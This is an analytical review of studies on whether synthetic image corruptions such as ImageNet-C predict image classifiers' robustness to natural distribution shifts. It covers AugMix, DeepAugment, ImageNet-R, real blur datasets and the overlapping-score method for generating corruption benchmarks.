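DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images, together raise accuracy on corruptions by 16 points and hardly change the result on ImageNet-V2. The ResNet-152 gains only 5 points on corruptions but has the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 in the study.

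The correlation is based on at most 116 models. If they were independent, Fisher's formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.40. So there is probably some relation, but a straight line accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A rough calculation suggests that chance measurement error isn't the main reason for the low correlation on ImageNet-V2. Such error can hide a correlation when the real differences between models are small, and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 runs only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, whereas it reaches 14 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions. The values listed for the non-standard models have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, or a variance of 0.5. The standard error on 10,000 images is about half a point, or a variance of 0.25. Even if all of that 0.25 were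 noise, half of the variance would still be real, and the correlation without noise would be about $0.24/\sqrt{0.5} = 0.34$. This probably overcorrects, because every model was tested on the same images and so shares much of the same chance error.

ObjectNet is a better test. In a published review of Taori and colleagues' paper, a referee who strongly supported publication wanted ObjectNet as the lead example, arguing that it differs most from the other benchmarks. The linear fit for standard models is also looser on ObjectNet, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 against 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, which leaves more variation for a proxy to explain. The average over corruptions explains almost none of it, since its correlation with ObjectNet is −0.01. The correlation for the attacks is −0.26.

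The correlations are higher for video frames. On the anchor frames, the average over corruptions correlates at 0.61 with ImageNet-Vid-Robust and at 0.52 with YTBB-Robust. Another referee called some of these correlations fairly strong and asked for an explanation. The final paper calls them significant and leaves the reason open. Video frames may be more like the corruptions because they often contain compression and motion blur, but the study doesn't test this. The paper's summary that there is "often little to no transfer" fits ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet much better than video.

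### Which single corruption predicts which shift

Specific corruptions could predict natural robustness well even if the average over corruptions doesn't, and Taori and colleagues say their result doesn't rule this out. In an appendix, they correlate every synthetic test with every natural one. The table below gives a selection of these correlations, using the saved versions of the corruptions. "Worst frame" refers to the consistency shifts.

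| Synthetic test | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Vid anchor | YTBB anchor | Vid worst frame | YTBB worst frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
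| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Artistic styles | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |

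(The averages differ slightly from the figures given earlier, such as 0.06 against −0.01 for ObjectNet. The paper doesn't explain why. It also describes the consistency shifts as "largely uncorrelated" with corruptions in one appendix, which is hard to square with the 0.65 and 0.52 in another.)

Brightness predicts ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet best, Gaussian blur predicts the anchor frames best, and the attacks predict the worst frames best. No synthetic test predicts ImageNet-A. The average predicts ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet poorly, partly because 8 of its 38 components are noise (four types, each counted twice), and none of the four correlates above 0.08 with either dataset.

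The synthetic tests that best predict robustness on the worst frames predict it poorly on ImageNet-V2, and the correlation for fog changes sign. One group of models could account for much of this pattern. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes in the pixels, which helps with noise, compression and the small differences between neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on those of YTBB-Robust. But Taori and colleagues found that these models become less robust to lowered contrast, and fog lowers contrast. A group that is unusually good on the worst frames, good on noise and bad on fog will produce a positive correlation for noise and a negative one for fog, however the other models perform. The same group has no special advantage on ImageNet-V2. A correlation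 can therefore depend as much on which kinds of models are compared as on how closely the corruption resembles the shift.

The correlation of 0.84 is also less useful than it looks, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy so much that the resulting models label fewer frames correctly than the ordinary models they derive from. Among versions of ResNet-50, it lowers accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points on YTBB-Robust. A developer who picked a model for its resistance to attacks would get one that does better than expected for its clean accuracy but still makes more mistakes than an ordinary model.

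How strongly robustness to a corruption correlates with robustness on ObjectNet also depends on whether the corrupted images are computed in memory or loaded from saved files. For brightness, the correlation is 0.11 with the in-memory images and 0.48 with the saved files. For Gaussian blur it rises from −0.07 to 0.40, and for saturation from 0.08 to 0.43. These differences are as large as those between different corruptions. The saved files have gone through JPEG compression, and the in-memory versions come from separate code, but the paper doesn't identify which of these causes the differences.

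The appendix contains 315 correlations, so the highest will look stronger than it really is. With this many models, chance alone would not produce a correlation of 0.56, but the order of brightness and saturation could easily be due to chance. A fair test of either would need new models.

### Predicting robustness and causing it

Even if brightness is the best available predictor for ImageNet-V2, training on images with altered brightness brought no real gain on that test. The network Taori and colleagues trained this way has an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with −0.36 for their ordinary ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy is almost a point lower. The network trained on altered saturation, which brought no real gain on video either, reaches −0.27.

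This is consistent with the correlation of 0.56. Across finished models, those that cope well with brightness changes also tend to do well on ImageNet-V2, but that doesn't mean that training a model to handle brightness changes will improve it on ImageNet-V2. A third factor could easily produce the correlation. For instance, a large and varied training set might contain many dim and overexposed scenes and also many unfamiliar compositions, so models trained on it would do better on both tests. Training on altered brightness supplies only the dim and bright pictures, and the network can learn to handle those without learning anything else. Taori and colleagues saw the same pattern among the corruptions themselves, where networks trained on one corruption were mostly robust only to that one.

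The correlation can therefore help someone choose among existing models like those in the study, but it is weak evidence of whether a training method's gains on synthetic corruptions will extend to natural shifts.

Conversely, training on a synthetic corruption can help under a natural shift even when robustness to that corruption is a weak predictor. On the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, robustness to greyscale pictures is one of the weakest predictors, with a correlation of 0.29. But the ResNet-50 trained on greyscale has an effective robustness of 6.9 points there, the highest of the networks trained on corruptions, and its accuracy is 1.8 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Training on JPEG compression adds 6.3 points of accuracy, and training on Gaussian noise adds 4.0. These gains did not recur consistently on the other shifts, and Taori and colleagues don't know why YTBB-Robust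 is different.

The evidence about causation is weaker than the evidence about correlation. It rests on one network per corruption and one training method, which draws a random severity for each image. This method can badly reduce accuracy on clean images, which is only 31.9% for the network trained on defocus blur. That network's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is +1.3 points, about as high as that of the Instagram models, but it is too inaccurate to be useful. The paper also reports that training on Gaussian blur gives no substantial robustness to dataset shifts, although its list of models contains none trained on Gaussian blur. Training on a milder mixture of clean and corrupted images might have worked better.

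### Larger and more varied training data

Training on more data was the only measure that improved robustness to several of the natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. The ResNet-152 from the earlier table does best on ImageNet-V2, at +2.1 points. Several models trained on the billion Instagram pictures reach about +1.5. The most accurate model in the study, an EfficientNet that used 300 million extra pictures from Google's internal JFT collection, reaches +1.1: its accuracy falls by 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would lose 8.6.

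Training on more data didn't always improve effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures scored −0.2 points, and the lowest score in the study, about −1.4, also came from a model trained on extra data.

To test whether the amount of data alone affects robustness, Taori and colleagues trained networks on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of ImageNet's training images, and separately on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not. They therefore credit larger and more diverse data, not size alone. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the experiments only made ImageNet smaller, and an effect might appear only above its full size. The models trained on extra data also came from different laboratories and differ in many ways besides the diversity of their images.

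### Two other large comparisons

A referee objected that the study relied too heavily on ImageNet, a carefully curated dataset, and asked for evidence beyond it. Two other large studies help address the objection, one with different methods and one with different data.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) scored 39 models on 23 robustness measures, including ImageNet-C. The measures agree closely with one another (median rank correlation 0.9), but they agree almost as closely with ImageNet accuracy (median 0.89), which accounts for about 75% of the variation in them. After removing the variation that ImageNet accuracy explains, the team found about one pattern stronger than chance in what remained, so the measures do share something beyond ImageNet accuracy, though not much.

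The study also used a simple statistical classifier to guess which of 12 groups a model belonged to, first from its ImageNet accuracy alone and then with one other score added. Most scores hardly improved the guesses. The most helpful ones came from video or separately collected pictures, not from altered versions of ImageNet. This is indirect evidence about proxies for natural robustness, since a score can distinguish two kinds of models without predicting how either handles a natural shift.

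Djolonga and colleagues tested the effect of training data with better controls than Taori and colleagues did, because they trained the same network on subsets of different sizes. Increasing the training set from about 1 million to 13 million images, with ten times as many training steps, cut errors by 20–30% on most of the shifted tests. This doesn't conflict with the small gains described above, which were in effective robustness rather than raw error.

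In the second study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) took nine types of network already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on other datasets, producing more than 31,000 networks. The data included wildlife camera photographs, tissue slides, satellite images, sketches and computer-rendered car interiors. They formed 172 pairs of datasets, each with one for training and another with the same classes for testing under a shift. They also applied 17 synthetic corruptions to the test pictures from each training dataset.

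The team computed rank correlations across the networks for every pair, then averaged them so that each of ten tasks counted equally. Error under the shift had a correlation of 0.44 with error on corrupted images and a slightly higher one, 0.49, with error on clean images. When the team adjusted the shifted error for clean error, using a fitted line much as in effective robustness, its correlation with the corruption scores fell to 0.01.

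This result generalizes the one for ImageNet-V2 and comes from much more varied data. But corruptions may still have been informative in some cases, since positive and negative values can cancel out to give an average near zero. Wenzel and colleagues found that corruption scores predicted more when networks were trained on artificial pictures (such as clip art or simulations) and tested on real ones than when the order was reversed. The adjustment also assumes a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy, which many of their pairs lacked. In some pairs, networks with almost identical clean accuracy differed widely under the shift, and in others every network failed.

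When a task had several natural shifted datasets, the best predictor of a network's accuracy on one was its average accuracy on the others, even after adjusting for clean accuracy. Some of these datasets resemble one another (one task includes both sketches and quick drawings), which makes the prediction easier. Still, this is a good reason for someone with the budget for a small natural test set to collect one before running more corruptions.

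### The shifts missing from the comparison

The referee who preferred ObjectNet also pointed out that the ImageNet study covered only some natural shifts, and named scenes at night and in bad weather among the missing ones. This is a serious gap for the proxy question, because synthetic fog is meant to imitate real fog, and none of the seven natural tests was built around fog, snow or darkness. Real blur is scarce as well. The people who prepared the two video collections checked each sequence by hand, partly to make sure that the objects were not very blurry. That was sensible for a test of classification, but it removed the pictures on which robustness to synthetic blur should matter most.

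The near-zero correlations therefore come from using noise, blur and simulated weather to predict the effects of a new round of photo collection or a chair lying on its side. They are good evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues say an earlier version of the study took the broader view that synthetic and real-world robustness are fundamentally distinct. The published correlations don't support a claim that broad, because the study never compared a corruption with the natural condition it imitates.

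## Really blurred photographs and artistic renditions

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues made that comparison for one condition, blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. Because the photographs are unaltered, the set, called Real Blurry Images, is a natural counterpart to the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C.

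The paper compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with eight altered versions of it and with ResNet-152, a larger network. One version was first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled pictures as the usual training set. Another has extra self-attention layers, which help a network relate distant parts of a picture. The other six use data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. The alterations are adversarial changes, speckle noise, repainting in artistic styles, AugMix, DeepAugment, and the last two combined.

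### AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix applies random combinations of simple edits to a training picture, such as shifting it or reducing its number of tones. DeepAugment, which is new in this paper, alters pictures by passing them through a second neural network. This network normally returns a picture much like its input, but Hendrycks and colleagues first damage it, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but distorted in ways that ordinary edits can't easily produce. They did this with one network built for image compression and one built for sharpening low-resolution pictures, then trained the classifier on the clean images and both distorted sets together. A variant that uses untrained networks with random weights does about as well on ImageNet-R (57.6% error, against 57.8% with the trained networks).

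Neither method uses any of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, but their effects may resemble some of those corruptions. Training on copies made with the sharpening network alone cut ResNet-50's error on pixelated images from 77% to 46% of AlexNet's, the largest gain on any corruption. A sharpening network normally works on low-resolution images like these, so part of the improvement on ImageNet-C may come from training on something similar. Only tests on natural images can show whether the rest of the improvement is useful.

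### Error rates on synthetic and real blur

All figures are percentages, and lower is better. Synthetic blur is the average error over ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Model | Clean error | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| + ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| + self-attention | 22.4 | 70.0 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
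| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| + artistic styles | 25.4 | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

(The paper also lists each blur separately. For ResNet-152, those four figures are scores relative to AlexNet, apparently copied from another table by mistake. Converted to error rates, they do average 58%.)

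Every change that lowered the mCE also lowered the error on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on this pattern and on the models' similar ranking on the two measures. They don't report a correlation coefficient, but in their table Pearson's $r$ between synthetic and real blur is 0.87 and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.94. However, the table has only ten models, and nine are versions of ResNet-50. Even if the models were independent, Fisher's formula would give an interval for $r$ of about 0.55 to 0.97.

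Clean accuracy doesn't explain the agreement between synthetic and real blur. The ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has a slightly higher error rate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but its error rate on real blur is 7 points lower. Without the adversarially trained model, whose clean error is about twice that of the others, the correlation with error on real blur is only 0.25 for clean error, compared with 0.94 for error on synthetic blur. So for this small set of models, the synthetic test provides information about performance on real blur that clean accuracy doesn't.

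Synthetic corruptions also seem to predict robustness better when they match the real condition. Training on speckle noise lowers the mCE by 8.4 points, slightly more than switching to ResNet-152 does (7.4), partly because three of the fifteen corruptions are noise. On real blur, switching to ResNet-152 gains 4.4 points and training on speckle noise only 1.8. Results on the synthetic blurs alone put the two in the same order as real blur, while the mCE reverses it.

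The size of the gains carries over less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. Across the nine models without adversarial training, each point gained on synthetic blur is associated with a gain of about a third of a point on real blur, so estimates based on the synthetic score would be far too high.

Some of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. On 1,000 pictures, an error rate near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even with all the models tested on the same pictures, chance could produce a gain of 2 points, but a gain of 7 points is probably real.

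The paper also gives no accuracy on sharp pictures of the same 100 classes, so readers can't work out from the table how much the blur itself lowers accuracy. The set covers only blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues never compared synthetic snow, fog or noise with real examples. They nevertheless conclude that ImageNet-C as a whole is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

### Two later tests with real cameras

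*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) provides a larger test, with 8,900 pictures taken by blind people who photographed things with their phones to learn what they were. Crowdworkers had marked 2,528 of the pictures as blurred. Across 90 models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's blurs went with 0.42 points on the blurred photographs, similar to the one-third of a point on Real Blurry Images. Accuracy is already about 32 points lower on the dataset's clean pictures than on ImageNet, and only about 6 points lower again on the blurred ones. The slope of 0.42 therefore reflects the change of photographer and subject as well as the blur.

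Bafghi and Gurari also report that robustness methods provide no effective robustness on their dataset. This is a little too negative, because they appear to have fitted the line of expected accuracy to all 100 of their models, not just the standard ones. On average, standard models fall 1.3 points below this line, models with robustness methods lie 0.1 points above it, and models trained on more data lie 3.7 points above it. Robustness methods therefore add about 1.4 points relative to standard models, and extra data adds about 5.

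Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result for augmentation in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on or off and with different shutter speeds, apertures and sensor sensitivities. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to simpler augmentations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the new photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%.

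This is a weak test of the two methods, since Baek and colleagues used them only to fine-tune an already trained network on about 1,000 original pictures. They also tested a released ResNet-50 that had trained with both methods from the start, and it scored 61.4% on the photographs, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But they list that model as having trained on ImageNet-21K too, so the augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

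### Results on ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and toys, is a harder test of transfer than real blur because none of ImageNet-C's corruptions imitates these renditions. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of ImageNet-R images. AugMix lowers this error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes hardly changes (7.9% for ResNet-50 and 8.0% with both methods), so better clean accuracy does not explain the 10.7-point improvement on ImageNet-R.

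ImageNet-C still doesn't reliably predict which method will help on ImageNet-R. Training on ImageNet-21K and training with AugMix give nearly the same mCE (65.8% and 65.3%) and nearly the same error on real blur. But on the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, AugMix's error is 3.9 points lower, a difference far too large to be chance.

The adversarially trained network makes the most errors on ImageNet-R of any model in the table, and it was already wrong on 25.1% of the ordinary photographs. It would still look the most robust if judged by residual robustness, because it loses 43.5 points between ordinary photographs and renditions, less than any other model.

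### Storefronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues built two more datasets in which they could change one attribute at a time. One of them, StreetView StoreFronts, contains Google StreetView pictures of businesses in 20 classes, such as bakeries and pharmacies. The training pictures come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, all from a new camera system. Each test set changes the year, the camera or the country.

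An ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 27.2% on pictures like those it trained on and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowers the error on the French pictures to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raises it to 59.1%. The older camera and earlier years add at most 1.4 points of error, so augmentation had almost no added error to remove, and those test sets provide little evidence about transfer either way. Outside researchers can't easily check the result. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, and Basart, a co-author, notes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that they couldn't release it.

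DeepFashion Remixed tests how well models recognize clothing when the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom changes. Because a picture can show several garments, the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the garments that are present above those that aren't. ResNet-50 scores 77.6 under familiar conditions and averages 55.1 over the eight changed ones. AugMix raises these scores by 2.8 and 2.2 points, and DeepAugment by 2.1 and 1.2. Both gains are smaller under the changed conditions, so the methods improve the model slightly without making it more robust.

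In one case, clothes that nobody is wearing, AugMix gains more than the average shows, raising the score from 50.5 to 57.3. Training on ImageNet-21K gives a higher score, 63.0.

Here too, imitating the shift directly helped less than repainting the training pictures in artistic styles. Deleting random rectangles from the pictures, which simulates hidden parts, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, while repainting raised it to 43.2.

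### The reply from Taori and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to a draft from late 2019 that had natural results only for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They set out to refute the claim, which Basart states in general terms, that synthetic methods such as data augmentation don't help on natural shifts. ImageNet-R provides a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute that claim but doesn't establish that synthetic gains usually carry over to natural shifts.

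In the published version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison and confirmed the gain. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix has an effective robustness of 11.2 points with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with a ResNet-50. It has no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, so the gain on renditions is compatible with the weak correlation of 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2.

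Models trained on more data do best on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. It's unclear how much of this is robustness. Instagram has plenty of drawings, tattoos and toys, so a training set of a billion Instagram pictures may include many renditions, in which case ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for a network trained on it. Both groups raise this problem, and neither could examine the training pictures. As on the other natural shifts, extra data doesn't always help. Several networks trained on ImageNet-21K or on 100 million Flickr pictures have an effective robustness near or below zero.

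The two papers differ more on adversarial training, where results for one version of the method don't necessarily hold for another. It made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-R in the table above, but Taori and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the model it derives from.

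### Does transfer depend on texture?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an explanation that would fit most of these results. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of fur, and less on an object's outline. Synthetic corruptions, real blur and artistic renditions such as an embroidered dog all alter texture and other local image statistics (the relations between neighbouring pixels). Training with an augmentation that disturbs texture should therefore make a network rely more on cues that survive all of these changes. It should help little with recognising a French shopfront or a chair on its side, where the texture is intact and the difficulty is an unfamiliar design or viewpoint.

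The explanation is plausible, and the lack of any gain on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet also fits it. However, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted a handful of datasets into the two groups after seeing the results, and they didn't measure how much each shift alters texture. Testing the explanation would require measuring that first and then predicting where augmentation helps.

Texture also can't fully explain the results, because methods that help with one texture shift don't always help with another. Training on speckle noise and training on artistic styles bring almost the same gain on real blur (1.8 and 2.0 points), but on ImageNet-R the gains are 1.8 and 5.4 points. One possible reason is that blur removes fine detail, while a rendition replaces it with texture that can mislead the network. Changes in exposure and sensor noise in the photographs by Baek and colleagues also alter local image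 statistics, yet fine-tuning with DeepAugment and AugMix didn't help there.

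## How families of corruption benchmarks are generated

Most of the studies described so far asked whether an existing benchmark, such as ImageNet-C, predicts natural robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C by judgement. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici start from the premise that a different choice might predict natural robustness better or worse. They therefore generated thousands of benchmarks from one set of corruptions, so that they could correlate robustness on each with robustness to natural shifts. Benchmarks generated at random under the same settings form a benchmark family, and comparing families shows the effect of a setting.

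The choice of corruptions affects how models compare. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, split ImageNet-C into two groups and added two corruptions of their own. "Border" paints the edge of a picture in a single random shade. "Obstruction" covers a randomly placed square that takes up at most 29% of the picture. The table gives error rates as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. ANT trains a network on noise chosen to be difficult for it.

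| Model | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 types) | Rest of ImageNet-C (7 types) | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Artistic styles | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT does 6 points better than AugMix on the first group and 3 points worse on the second. On border and obstruction, three of the four robust models do worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. DeepAugment does worst of all, although it is the best model on both parts of ImageNet-C.

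The team first needed a way to tell which corruptions test nearly the same thing. If they had drawn corruptions at random from a long list that happened to contain a dozen blurs, most of the benchmarks would mainly have measured robustness to blur.

### The overlapping score

Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also makes it more robust to the other. To measure the overlap between corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, Laugros and colleagues train three copies of the same network with the same settings. They train the standard copy only on clean images. For copy $m_1$, they apply $c_1$ to half of the images in each training batch, and for $m_2$ they do the same with $c_2$.

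They then calculate how much of its clean accuracy each copy keeps under each corruption:

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

$A_c$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on test images with corruption $c$, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy on the same images without it. Unlike residual robustness, this is a ratio, and a larger value is better. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

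The numerator of the first fraction is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, and the denominator is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$. The second fraction swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Suppose the standard copy keeps 0.40 of its accuracy on $c_1$ and 0.50 on $c_2$. The copy trained on $c_1$ keeps 0.90 and 0.60, and the copy trained on $c_2$ keeps 0.50 and 0.90. On $c_2$, training on $c_1$ gains 0.10, while training on $c_2$ itself gains 0.40. On $c_1$, the corresponding gains are 0.10 and 0.50. The score is

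$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.10}{0.40} + \frac{0.10}{0.50}\right) = \frac{0.25 + 0.20}{2} = 0.225$$

On average, training on one of these corruptions gives slightly less than a quarter of the benefit of training directly on the other.

The division makes the scores comparable. A mild corruption leaves little accuracy to regain, so its raw gains would suggest that it overlaps with no other corruption. After the division, two identical corruptions score 1, however mild they are, and two corruptions that give no protection against each other score 0.

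But the division also makes the score unreliable for mild corruptions. If the standard copy keeps 0.87 under a slight brightness change and the copy trained on that change keeps 0.90, the denominator is only 0.03. A difference of 0.01 in the numerator then changes the fraction by about 0.33. A difference that small can arise by chance on the team's test set, which had 5,000 validation images from 100 ImageNet classes.

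Averaging the two directions also hides asymmetry. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) reports a pair of image alterations in which training on one raised accuracy on the other by over 30%, while training in the reverse direction raised it by less than 10%. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.1 give the same overlapping score as two fractions of 0.45, although in the first case a developer would want to know which alteration to train on. The formula also sets negative averages to 0, so a pair that harms each other's robustness gets the same score as a pair with no connection. Such pairs may well exist, since *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) reports that corruptions from different groups can offset each other's robustness.

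### From 40 corruptions to six categories

The team computed the score for all 780 pairs of 40 candidate corruptions. This required training only 41 networks, because the network trained on a given corruption is reused for all 39 of its pairs. Training that many networks still takes considerable computation. For the earlier paper, the team trained thirty networks to compare the ImageNet-C corruptions on two architectures, which took two weeks on a single graphics processor. The computation required probably explains why they used the small ResNet-18 and only 100 ImageNet classes for the 41 networks.

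Each corruption has 40 overlapping scores, one for each candidate. The team treated each corruption's scores as a point in 40-dimensional space and grouped the points with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

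The team chose the number of categories, $K$, by stopping once corruptions in the same category had a mean overlapping score above 0.5. This means that training on one corruption brings, on average, at least half the benefit of training on another in its category. The rule gave six categories. Category 1 mixes several kinds of damage, so a category needn't correspond to a single recognisable kind.

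K-means can produce a mixed category because it compares whole lists of overlap scores. Two corruptions that overlap with hardly any others have lists that are almost all zeros, so their points lie close together even if training on one doesn't help with the other. The 0.5 rule limits this, but it applies to an average, so individual pairs can fall well below 0.5.

When corruptions are grouped by whether training on one helps with the others, the groups don't quite match the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich used for ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and digital). *Robust Weight Signatures* broadly supports the four groups, using networks trained on one corruption and tested on the others. But Laugros and colleagues found substantial overlap across three of them. Blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression all damage texture, and training on one of these tends to help with the rest. Because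 of this overlap, ImageNet-C gives far more weight to texture than to, say, brightness, even though its four groups are almost equal in size, with three or four corruptions each.

The team also checked the categories using 21 trained models, the same set they later used to compare benchmarks with natural shifts. For each pair of corruptions, they correlated the models' robustness to one with their robustness to the other. The mean correlation was 0.67 for pairs in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different categories.

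This is the best evidence that the categories are meaningful, because it doesn't depend on the small networks the team used to derive them. The correlation for any one pair is very uncertain, since there are so few models and many of them are related. But the gap between the two averages is much less likely to be due to chance, because each average covers many pairs.

The correlation of 0.67 also shows that corruptions in the same category are not interchangeable, since a linear fit would explain only about 45% of the variation. One blur is a rough substitute for another, which is a reason to consider including several corruptions from each category.

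### Algorithm 1 and the substitution procedure

In the paper's Algorithm 1, which generates the benchmarks, $n$ sets the number of categories represented and $k$ sets the number of corruptions from each.

1. Pick $n$ of the six categories at random.
2. From each of these, pick $k$ different corruptions at random.
3. Put the $n \times k$ corruptions together as one benchmark.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 different benchmarks.

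With $n = 6$ and $k = 2$, every benchmark has twelve corruptions, two from each category. If the 40 candidates were spread as evenly as possible over the six categories, these settings would allow about 44 million different benchmarks.

The settings make it possible to separate the effect of the number of categories from the effect of the number of corruptions. A benchmark with more categories usually has more corruptions too, so if it predicts natural robustness better, either could be the reason. Two corruptions from each of six categories and four from each of three both make twelve, so comparing those two families changes only the number of categories and not the total. Comparing $k = 1$ with $k = 2$ at $n = 6$ doubles the number of corruptions while keeping the same number of categories.

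The 1,000 benchmarks in a family overlap, so they are not independent tests. Two benchmarks with twelve corruptions each, drawn from evenly filled categories, share between three and four corruptions on average. A large family gives a stable estimate of how benchmarks built from these 40 corruptions behave, but it gives little information about other corruptions.

Algorithm 1 produces only balanced benchmarks, in which every represented category has the same number of corruptions. To study balance, the team used a substitution procedure that replaces a corruption from one category with one from another. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of the number of corruptions per category, which is 0 for every benchmark Algorithm 1 produces.

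A swap must keep the benchmark's size and number of categories constant, or their effects would again be mixed up with the effect of imbalance. Replacing one corruption with another that the benchmark doesn't yet contain keeps the size constant. To keep the number of categories constant, the category that loses a corruption must have at least one left, and the new corruption must come from a category that is already represented.

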